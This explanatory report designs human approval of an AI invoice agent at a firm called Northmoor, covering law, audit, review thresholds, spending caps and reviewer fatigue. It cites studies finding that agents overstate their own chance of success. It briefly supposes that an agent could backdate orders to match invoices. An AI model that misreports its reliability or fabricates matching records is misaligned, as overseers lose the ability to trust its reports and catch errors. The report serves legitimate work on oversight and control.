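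Approvers tend to write only "OK" in the reason field. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the person justify the decision in writing before approving or rejecting. If Northmoor required this for all 200 large payments a month, the manager would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Northmoor could instead ask her to record a fact she had to find out, such as "rang the warehouse at 10:50, no returns". It could limit this to payments where the fact matters, such as those for goods that often arrive damaged.

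Suppose an internal auditor samples 25 of the month's approvals, including the carton invoice. She checks that the amount and account in the proposal match the bank's entry. She looks up the mandate in force on 13 October and confirms that the manager had authority to approve the payment and did not prepare it. Then she repeats the decision using only the saved copies and reaches the same answer as the manager. But the warehouse's files show that the cartons went back on 7 October and that nobody logged the return until the 15th. She therefore reports a fault in the warehouse. If she had only the manager's signature, she would probably have reported a fault in accounts payable instead.

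She can learn more from approval times across many payments. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of failing attention. They add that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. A fast approval may be for a simple invoice, and a slow one may mean that the manager left the payment open during lunch. But 90 approvals between three and four o'clock are hard to explain away, and the finance director is responsible for that pattern.

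The sample contains only payments that went through the approval gate, so the auditor should also take 25 payments from the bank statement and look for the record behind each. This is how she would find a £15,000 payment that nobody approved.

### The EU AI Act

Much of the law on human review protects individuals from decisions that machines make about them, and little of it applies to paying an ordinary supplier invoice. The EU AI Act requires human oversight only of systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, promoting or dismissing people and systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, but not systems for paying invoices. The Act can apply to a company outside the EU if the system's output is intended for use there, so it could cover a British company that uses AI to screen job applicants for its Dublin office.

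The European Commission's *Article 14* binds the provider, broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For biometric identification, the article bars acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

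Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that this split misplaces the duty. Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, yet the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, and its causes include workload and working conditions that the provider cannot control. They argue that deployers should also have a duty to address the causes they control. On that reading, an employer that gave a recruiter 40 seconds per applicant would have a problem under Article 26, even if the provider had put many warnings on the screen. This is their interpretation, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

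They also point out that a provider can protect itself by warning reviewers to doubt the system, but a reviewer who then rejects too many correct outputs harms the deployer and the people concerned. Often nobody can say which outputs are correct. Suppose a recruitment system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would fail a vendor's fairness test set at 80%. The reviewer may still decide that the selection was fair, and it may or may not be lawful under EU discrimination law, which relies less on fixed percentages.

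In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that delays when Articles 14 and 26 of the Act apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. The amending regulation does not change the wording of either article, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

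It does amend Article 4, which covers all AI systems and so would apply to an EU company's invoice agent. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who work with these systems, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training the accounts payable manager would count towards this duty, but the duty does not cover how long she gets for each request.

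### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds organisations that process personal data within its scope, whether or not they use AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, with safeguards, when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The right protects individuals, such as employees and loan applicants, but not a supplier that is a company.

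An employer can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Regulators say the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. The test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the British version of the rule, is similarly whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

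In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay, had argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the lending decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated even when the person making it has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

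This matters to companies that have a person make the final decision in an otherwise automated process. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, gives recruiters a matching score for each candidate and leaves shortlisting and final selection to them. If recruiters in the EU nearly always followed the score, a rejected candidate could argue that the score was the decision. To rebut this, an employer would need records of what else the recruiters considered and of cases where they departed from the score.

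### Financial controls at US-listed companies

US rules on financial reporting cover invoice payments. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies that file annual reports with the US securities regulator to assess their internal control over financial reporting, and the larger ones must also have an outside auditor give an opinion on it. The Act does not cover a privately owned British company such as Northmoor, but if a US-listed group bought Northmoor, the group's auditors might well test the manager's approvals.

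Standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) require auditors to test whether a control works as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013), by the PCAOB's staff, warns that checking for a manager's sign-off provides little or no evidence by itself that the control is effective. Auditors should look at what the manager compares, how large a difference prompts her to investigate, and what she does about the differences she finds. If she relies on a computer-generated report, they also need evidence that the report is accurate and complete.

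An auditor at Northmoor would therefore ask the manager what would make her refuse an invoice, and ask to see one she had refused. The auditor would also test whether the screen shows her the right figures, since the agent may have misread the invoice. The decision record helps with these checks, but it can't make up for an approver who has never learned what to look for.

### California's law on firing and discipline

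On 30 September 2026 California enacted a law on the use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and binds private and public employers. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on such a system for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

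The law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data the system used. Suppose attendance software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for six absences, but the badge reader at his entrance was broken that week. The reviewer could find the same six absences in the badge data and confirm the dismissal. The law also lets her use other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations and witness interviews, and a sensible employer would require some.

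The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law does not define "primarily". This is a problem for employers because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. It would struggle to do that without a record of what the reviewer looked at.

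The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but it gives employees no separate right to sue. It also leaves out hiring and promotion, which a broader bill would have covered had the governor not vetoed it in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Unionised employers can be exempt if their collective agreement expressly waives the law and protects workers in other specified ways.

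### When an agent's payment counts as authorised

A payment can count as authorised in law even though nobody at the company approved it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by a US law firm, sets out how American rules treat payments that an agent starts:

| Payment | When the customer is bound | Who tends to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial payment orders and wire transfers (Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A) | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer, even if it did not authorise the payment |
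| Electronic transfers from a consumer's account (Regulation E) | The consumer gave the agent the login details, even if the agent exceeded its instructions | The consumer |
| Consumer credit cards (Regulation Z) | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The consumer; in practice the merchant, if the consumer successfully disputes the goods or their delivery |

The commercial rule applies to supplier payments. If an American company's agent pays the wrong account through the agreed procedure, the company will generally have to recover the money from whoever received it. This is a strong reason to make the manager's approval part of the procedure agreed with the bank. If the procedure requires her signature and the bank releases a payment without it, the company has a much better claim against the bank. It does not gain that claim if the approval exists only in its own software.

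The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised if the payer, here Northmoor, consented to it in the form agreed with its bank. Larger businesses can agree to give up some of the regulations' protections. Before the agent goes live, the finance director should read the bank agreement and find out whether a request from the agent's login alone would count as Northmoor's consent.

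Goodwin thinks it is fairly clear how losses are divided between customers and banks, and expects harder disputes between customers and the companies that provide payment agents. Suppose a traveller's AI agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The traveller can argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, even though nobody wrote that down. No statute settles the point, so a court would have to consider what the traveller asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

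For this reason Goodwin advises providers to set limits much like those in Northmoor's mandate, and to specify how much discretion the agent has over anything those limits don't cover. The firm does not consider a ticked box enough evidence of authority, because the record needs to establish what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. Customers should also be able to narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, and the change should take effect before the agent's next payment.

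## Deciding which actions need a person

Northmoor's finance director chose £10,000 as the payment threshold because it was a round number and meant the manager would review only about 200 invoices a month. He could instead have calculated it from what a review costs and what it is likely to save.

### The break-even rule

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
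- q, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops
- L, the loss the company could not recover if a wrong action went ahead
- c, the cost of the review, including the delay

If nobody reviews a payment, its expected loss is p × L. If the manager reviews it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, but the company also pays c. The review therefore saves p × q × L on average, and it pays when p × q × L is more than c. The threshold is the loss at which the two are equal:

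L = c / (p × q)

Suppose a review takes eight minutes and the manager's time costs £90 an hour, including overheads and the cost of keeping suppliers waiting. Each review then costs £12.

| Case | p | q | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established supplier | 0.5% | 60% | £4,000 |
| New supplier | 5% | 60% | £400 |
| Established supplier, weak review | 0.5% | 14% | About £17,100 |

Strictly, L is the unrecoverable loss, not the invoice amount. Money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered, while a regular supplier will usually credit a duplicate payment. Northmoor uses the invoice amount because software can read it and nobody knows in advance which kind of mistake a payment contains. This makes the threshold somewhat stricter than necessary.

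Improving a weak review can save more than dropping it, even though the last row implies that a company with poor reviewers should review less. Suppose Northmoor runs seeded tests, in which someone places known wrong requests among the real ones with payment blocked, and the manager stops only 14% of them. Without a review, a £10,000 payment has an expected loss of £50. With her review, the total cost is £55, made up of £43 in expected losses and £12 for her time. If she caught 60%, the total would be £32. Dropping the review would therefore save £5 a payment, but improving it to that level would save £23. Instead of letting payments of up to £17,100 through unreviewed, Northmoor should find out why she misses so much, or add a control that doesn't depend on her, such as software that spots two invoices for one delivery.

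The same arithmetic shows when a longer review is worthwhile. Suppose ringing the warehouse takes ten minutes, which costs £15, and raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%. The call then saves more than it costs, on average, for invoices above £15,000 (£15 / (0.005 × 0.2)). Under this rule, the manager would have rung about the £18,400 carton invoice and learned that 1,000 of the cartons had been returned.

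### Where the rule fails

The rule uses averages, so it suits losses that a company can absorb many times over. Suppose an action has one chance in a million of costing Northmoor £2m. With a 60% catch rate, reviewing it is worth £1.20 on average, so Northmoor would skip the review under the rule. But if losing £2m would bankrupt the company, the savings on reviews could not make up for it. Northmoor should forbid the agent to take such an action, or cap the possible loss, however unlikely the mistake.

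When the law requires a person to review an action, the organisation must provide that review whatever it costs. This applies, for example, to a Californian employer that must have a person corroborate a dismissal.

The most common problem is that nobody knows p. If Northmoor checks 1,000 past payments and finds five wrong ones, its best estimate is 0.5%. With so few errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, which puts the threshold anywhere from £10,000 down to about £1,700. The finance director's round number might be right. He has no error history for a new agent or model, so he should start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence comes in. He also needs someone to check a random sample of payments below the threshold, because otherwise nobody would count the errors there.

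Sampling has another benefit if one error can cause more. For example, an agent might judge whether a price is normal by looking at earlier invoices. If it pays one overcharge that nobody notices, the next overcharge looks normal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action, a the share of actions that nobody reviews, and β the rate at which errors spread, so that the harm per unreviewed action grows to h × (1 + βa). If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. If they do spread and h is below c, the best share to leave unreviewed is

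a = (c − h) / (2βh)

provided the result is between 0 and 1. In the worked example, h is a third of the review cost and the answer is 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions even though no single review would pay for itself. That answer implies a β of about 1.3, an illustrative value that nobody measured. The formula also has no catch rate, which amounts to assuming that reviewers stop every error.

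### Many small payments

With the threshold at £4,000, the agent could spend £234,000 in a day without approval by making sixty payments of £3,900. The break-even rule treats these as sixty separate risks, but a single misread price format could make all sixty wrong. For actions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend layers of containment, including a budget cap.

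Northmoor's mandate already has two aggregate caps, £40,000 per supplier and £4.5m per month. If all sixty payments went to one supplier, the first cap would hold the eleventh. If they went to sixty suppliers, neither cap would hold any of them, so Northmoor also needs a daily cap. Suppose payments below £4,000 usually total about £105,000 a day and have not passed £140,000 on any day in the past year. A daily cap of £150,000 would rarely interrupt ordinary work and would hold the thirty-ninth payment of £3,900 at the latest. The finance director should also ask whether the company could survive losing £150,000, because the agent can pay out that much before anyone looks.

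An organisation that changes its approval threshold should also adjust its spending caps. If Northmoor lowers the threshold from £10,000 to £4,000, payments between those amounts will need the manager's approval and stop counting towards the monthly cap on unapproved payments. The £4.5m cap would then be about twice what the agent normally spends without approval, so the finance director should cut it to perhaps £2.5m. He should also apply the caps to any 30-day period, because caps that reset on the first of the month let the agent pay a supplier £40,000 on 31 October and another £40,000 the next day.

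### What people do near a threshold

People learn where a threshold is and keep below it. The best evidence comes from public procurement, where officials can use a simpler procedure for contracts under a set value. If nobody adjusted contract values, the number of contracts would change smoothly across the threshold, so economists look for an excess of contracts just below it, which they call bunching.

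Colombia's purchasing thresholds make it easier to separate the effect of a threshold from officials' preference for round numbers, because they depend on each public body's budget and the minimum wage and so change every January. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) analysed purchases from 2015 to 2026. Just below the small-purchase threshold, they found 49,631 more purchases than a smooth curve would predict, which was 86% of all purchases within 5% below it. This excess moved with the threshold each year. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value, showed no excess below the higher threshold where open tenders begin.

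Other purchases did bunch below the tender threshold. They averaged 3.5 bidders, compared with 7.0 for purchases just above it, and the discounts were smaller, at 4.6% compared with 8.7%. Officials chose which purchases to keep below the threshold, so the procedure may not account for the whole difference. Colombian law lets a contract's value grow by up to half after the award, and 46.2% of these purchases eventually exceeded the threshold.

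An official can get a purchase under a threshold in two ways. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) gives the example of a $7,250 purchase with a threshold of $7,112, where the official can lower the estimate to $6,900 or divide the purchase into two contracts of $4,000. In its data on Colombian national bodies, officials mostly lowered the estimate at the small-purchase threshold and seemed to favour splitting at the tender threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also found that splitting explained little of the cluster of purchases just below the small-purchase threshold. Those purchases were no more likely than others to have a similar purchase by the same body within 45 days, although they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier.

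Northmoor's caps limit splitting, but they don't stop a buyer from ordering £3,900 of goods and adding £1,500 afterwards. The software should add up everything Northmoor has paid or owes on an order and compare the total with the threshold.

Bunching also occurs outside Colombia. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found it below newly introduced thresholds in the Czech Republic, especially for construction and services. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, found it in Italian public works, though only in administrations led by appointed officials. In Colombia, elected local governments bunched more than appointed national agencies at the small-purchase threshold, so whether officials are elected or appointed doesn't predict much by itself.

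Economists disagree about how much harm this does. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost none at the small-purchase threshold, where manipulation reduced the final price. In US federal procurement, Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that extra scrutiny deterred officials from making some purchases and that contracts under more scrutiny performed worse. A cluster of purchases below the threshold may therefore mean that the procedure above it does more harm than good, which Northmoor should consider before tightening any controls.

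All of these studies are about officials. An invoice agent may have no reason to avoid a review, but the buyers and suppliers who send it invoices do. Northmoor can look for bunching by counting invoices in bands of £100. If it finds sixty between £3,900 and £4,000 but only fifteen in the next band up, someone should read the sixty. It could also lower the threshold to £3,700 for three months and see whether the bunching moves to just below that amount.

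### Actions with no price, or an unfamiliar one

An email accepting a new price list has no amount, so no payment threshold will hold it for approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, atypical behaviour and anything above a limit the user has set. In the break-even rule, L is larger for actions that nobody can undo or that affect many records, and p is larger or unknown for unfamiliar actions. But software can apply these criteria only if someone turns them into conditions it can check.

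Northmoor can list the irreversible actions, as its mandate already does for emails, and can measure breadth by counting actions. One query about a missing delivery note is harmless, but if the delivery-note system fails, the agent might send the same query to 600 suppliers in one morning. A limit of 20 emails an hour would stop the agent early.

Novelty is harder to define. IMDA gives the example of an agent that chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median, and the same test works for invoices. If a supplier usually bills about £900 and sends an invoice for £3,500, the software can hold the invoice even though it is below the threshold. Northmoor might also treat a supplier as new until it has paid ten of the supplier's invoices without a problem. Until Northmoor has better figures, it could apply the £400 threshold to both unusual invoices and new suppliers.

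The software should check the conditions in a fixed order. Huang and Zhou put the rules that block an action first, then those that allow it, and send whatever remains to a person. Suppose the agent proposes paying £300 to a supplier that the purchasing department has suspended. The amount is small enough to go through without approval, but the software checks for suspended suppliers first and blocks the payment. Huang and Zhou sort actions into categories by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. They warn that safe actions get held up if there are too few categories, and that too many take a lot of work to maintain.

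Northmoor's mandate prohibits any action it doesn't cover, rather than sending it to a manager for approval. That seems the better choice here, because a manager may not know what to check in a request nobody planned for.

### Using the agent's confidence

If the agent could estimate the chance of error for each payment, Northmoor could use that figure instead of an average. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show that such an agent should ask a person when its probability of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost). This is the break-even rule for a reviewer who catches every error. For a £4,000 payment and a £12 review, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99.7% sure, or less than 99.5% sure if the reviewer catches 60% of errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that any consistent bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost.

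The researchers then tested eight language models on hotel bookings, loan applications, abusive comments and film preferences, using records of what people had actually decided. When they said nothing about costs, the accuracy at which a model switched from asking to acting ranged from 53% to over 100%. A figure over 100% means the model would probably have asked more than half the time even when certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

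Telling a model what errors cost helped in some cases. The researchers told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, then counted how often each one correctly chose between asking and acting:

| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | Costs stated and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% |

Further training raised the Qwen model to 100% on almost every test, but the prompt gave it an accuracy figure for each case. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. An invoice agent receives no such figure. Losing a £4,000 payment at Northmoor also costs about 333 times as much as a review, well above the highest ratio used in the training, which was 50.

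Longer tasks have given worse results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
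| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Northmoor could correct for estimates that were too high, but these estimates also barely separated good solutions from bad ones. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the agent was no better at identifying failures. These tasks were much harder than matching invoices, and newer models may do better, so Northmoor would have to test its own agent.

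That test has to cover more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 25 of Northmoor's 5,000 monthly payments are wrong and the agent reports 99.5% confidence in each of the 5,000, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help a reviewer find the 25 errors.

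*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents overestimated their success, but concluded that their confidence scores still helped to rank cases. Suppose Northmoor sorts last month's payments by confidence and finds 15 of the 25 errors in the lowest tenth. The error rate is then 3% in that tenth and about 0.2% in the rest, which gives thresholds of about £670 and £9,000. If the lowest tenth contains only two or three errors, about as many as expected by chance, Northmoor should ignore the scores.

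*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a more formal method. It uses a set-aside group of examples to choose the confidence cut-off, and gives a statistical guarantee on the error rate among the answers that no person sees. The method was designed for multiple-choice questions, and such guarantees generally hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. They also need a lot of data when errors are rare. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one unreviewed payment in 1,000 is wrong, Northmoor would need about 3,000 checked payments with no errors.

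Developers may eventually train agents to estimate their chances of success more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent during training for correctly predicting whether its current attempt will succeed. For now, Northmoor could hold a payment when the agent's confidence is low, but it should not release a payment that another rule would hold just because the agent's confidence is high.

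### The approver's time

Each of these conditions sends more invoices to the manager. Suppose about 500 invoices a month are over £4,000 and the other conditions hold another 500. At eight minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 133 hours, which is most of a full-time job. If a cautious finance director added conditions until the software held 4,000 invoices a month, reviewing them at the same pace would take 533 hours. One person working 150 hours a month would have just over two minutes for each invoice.

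The break-even rule does not account for this because it treats c and q as fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that reviewers' capacity does not grow just because agents produce more work. When a missed defect seems unlikely to have consequences, even a careful reviewer can rationally choose to skim. At Northmoor, the eight-minute review that caught 60% of errors would shrink to two minutes and catch a smaller share, on large invoices as well as small ones.

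Turan (2026), an independent researcher, simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, mostly hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard built from fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action at or above a chosen score went to a reviewer.

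Turan first examined whether reviewers would agree on which actions were risky. He had a language model label the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

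He then assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer did:

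| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was worse than escalating 64% to 72% of them at every capacity. But this is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers. He says the result follows directly from that assumption. The formula also does not account for rest. The percentages would not carry over to Northmoor anyway, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, while only about 0.5% of the agent's payments are wrong.

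Turan also limits his argument to judgements with no objective answer. Northmoor can usually establish eventually whether it owed an invoice, so it can measure how well the manager and the software judge invoices. Deciding whether an oddly worded email commits the company to something is closer to the kind of judgement Turan discusses.

Northmoor can use the idea that each extra review may weaken the others. Suppose its manager tired as Turan assumes, with a capacity of 50 reviews a day. At 1,000 invoices a month, she would review about 48 a day and her catch rate would stay at 100%. At 4,000, she would review about 190 a day and her average catch rate would fall to 49%. Even if fatigue actually lowers her catch rate much more slowly, she should review the invoices with the largest expected losses first.

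The finance director should set the number of reviews to fit the hours available. If the break-even rule holds more invoices than the manager can review properly, each extra review is still worth more than it costs, which is a reason to appoint a second approver. If he doesn't appoint one, he should openly raise the threshold and accept the risk rather than let the manager skim.

### Tiers for Northmoor

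The tiers below would replace the £10,000 threshold in October's mandate. Payments without approval cannot exceed £40,000 to one supplier in any 30 days, £150,000 in total in a day, or £2.5m in total in any 30 days. If about 100 invoices a month are over £15,000, calls to the warehouse add 17 hours a month to the manager's 133. The total of 150 hours is a full-time job, and she has other duties, so Northmoor would need a second approver from the start.

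| Tier | What it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Matched invoices up to £4,000 from established suppliers, within all three caps; up to 20 template emails an hour | The agent proceeds, and a clerk checks 100 random payments a month |
| Standard approval | Invoices over £4,000 and up to £15,000; invoices over £400 from new suppliers, or at more than twice a supplier's usual amount; payments past a cap or with an open return; all other emails about invoices | An approver takes about eight minutes to decide |
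| Extended approval | Invoices over £15,000 and up to £100,000 | An approver also rings the warehouse, which takes about ten minutes more |
| Staff only | Invoices over £100,000; changes to supplier records, orders or the 1% matching limit | The agent cannot make the request, so one member of staff prepares it and another approves it |
| Not listed | Everything else | The software refuses |

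## Approving payments and supplier changes

Most of Northmoor's tiers depend on the amount of an invoice, but a small payment that looks correct can still go to a fraudster's bank account. Someone may have added that account to the supplier record months before the invoice arrived. An approval path for payments therefore has to start with the supplier record and continue until someone has compared the bank statement with the books.

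| Step | What an agent can do alone | What a person must approve | Evidence the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier set-up | Collect documents, look up the company register, screen names against the sanctions list | Every new supplier record | The register entry, the buyer's reason for choosing the supplier, proof of who owns the bank account |
| Order | Draft a repeat order at an agreed price | Every order | The stock level or request behind it, the price agreement, the budget left |
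| Invoice matching | Match invoices within 1% of the order, ask for missing documents | Larger differences, and orders dated after the invoice | The invoice, order and delivery note side by side |
| Bank details | Report that an invoice shows a different account | Every change | A note of a call to a contact already on file |
| Payment release | Request payments within the thresholds and caps | Everything the software holds | The amount, payee and account exactly as the bank will receive them |
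| Reconciliation | Pair bank entries with ledger entries and list the rest | Corrections and write-offs | The bank's own statement and the supplier's |

The invoice agent's mandate does not cover the first two steps. If Northmoor wants help with them, it should use a separate agent that has no access to payments.

### From a new supplier to a matched invoice

Suppose a buyer wants to order paint from a company Northmoor has never used. The set-up agent asks for the company's legal name, registration number, VAT number and bank details, then compares them with Companies House, the UK's company register. One clerk enters the record and another approves it. The clerks still have to ask the buyer how he found the company, because a fraudster can quote a real company's registration number.

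The clerk should also record a named contact and a telephone number, taken from the signed contract or a meeting with the supplier. Later checks on the bank details will depend on this record.

The buyer approves the order because he knows what the company needs. The order should also predate the invoice. If the accounts software accepts a later order, a buyer can write one to match the invoice, and an agent with access to orders might do the same to clear a backlog. Northmoor should hold any invoice that predates its order for the buyer's manager, who can ask why nobody raised an order first.

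An agent saves the most work at the matching step. When it finds a difference in price, it should ask the buyer, since the accounts payable manager can't know whether the buyer agreed to a 5% increase by phone. Whoever decides needs to see the documents themselves, because the agent's summary will repeat anything the agent misread. The software should search for duplicates by supplier, amount and date as well as by invoice number, because otherwise it will treat "7731" and "INV-7731" as two invoices.

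Services need different evidence from goods. A boiler repair, for example, produces no delivery note, so Northmoor's mandate leaves the invoice to staff. The factory manager, who knows whether the boiler works, should confirm the repair before anyone pays.

### Conditions that override the amount

Seven facts about a counterparty or its request should hold a payment however small it is:

| Condition | How the software can detect it | What would release the payment |
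|---|---|---|
| New supplier | Northmoor has never paid it | An approver checks the set-up file and the first invoice |
| Changed bank details | The account on the invoice differs from the record, or the record has changed since the last payment | A call to a contact already on file, then approval by a second person |
| Name and account mismatch | The bank's name check returns anything except a match | The supplier explains the difference through the contact on file |
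| Possible sanctions match | The supplier, an owner or its bank resembles a name on the sanctions list | A compliance officer establishes that it is someone else |
| Related party | The supplier shares an address, bank account or director with an employee | Someone with no connection to either approves the purchase |
| Dormant supplier revived | No payments for 12 months | A clerk confirms that the company still trades and still uses the account |
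| Unusual urgency | The requested payment date is earlier than the agreed terms, or someone asks to skip a step | The buyer confirms the reason with the supplier's usual contact |

The break-even formula supports the same conclusion. If one in five changed bank accounts were fraudulent, the formula would put the threshold at about £100. Even that would understate the potential loss, because the formula counts only the current invoice, and a false account in the supplier record would receive every later payment too.

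Northmoor's tiers set a £400 threshold for new suppliers, so a first invoice of £350 would go through without approval. Holding the first payment for approval, whatever the amount, prevents this. The £400 threshold can then apply to the next nine payments.

The sanctions condition differs from the others because no approver can waive it. UK law generally forbids making funds available to people on the sanctions list without a licence, and the Treasury can fine a company even if it did not know it was doing so. Most matches will be coincidences of name, but the compliance officer needs full names, dates of birth, addresses and registration numbers to rule out a match, not just a note saying "Different company, seen this before".

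Urgency is the hardest condition to write as a rule. Comparing the requested payment date with the supplier's payment terms works better than having a language model look for urgent wording, because fraudsters can write calmly and honest suppliers often complain. If a supplier on 30-day terms asks for money by this afternoon, the software can hold the payment whatever the tone of the email.

The software checks these conditions, like the rule on suspended suppliers, before it checks the amount. An instruction from a senior colleague should not switch any of them off, since fraudsters often pose as senior colleagues.

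### What false payment requests cost

Many requests to change an account arrive by email. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates the email account of a supplier, executive or lawyer and asks for money to go somewhere new. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Dividing the losses by the complaints gives the averages in the last column:

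| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95bn | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77bn | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05bn | $123,000 |

Wire transfers and ACH, the US network for batch bank transfers, accounted for 86% of the transactions that victims of this fraud reported in 2025. The figures cover only reported cases and include home buyers as well as companies paying suppliers, so the average is a poor guide to a typical invoice fraud.

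Only 135 of the complaints made in 2025 mentioned AI, and their losses came to $30.3m, about 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an email. Still, a company that trains its staff only to spot fake voices will not address most of the problem.

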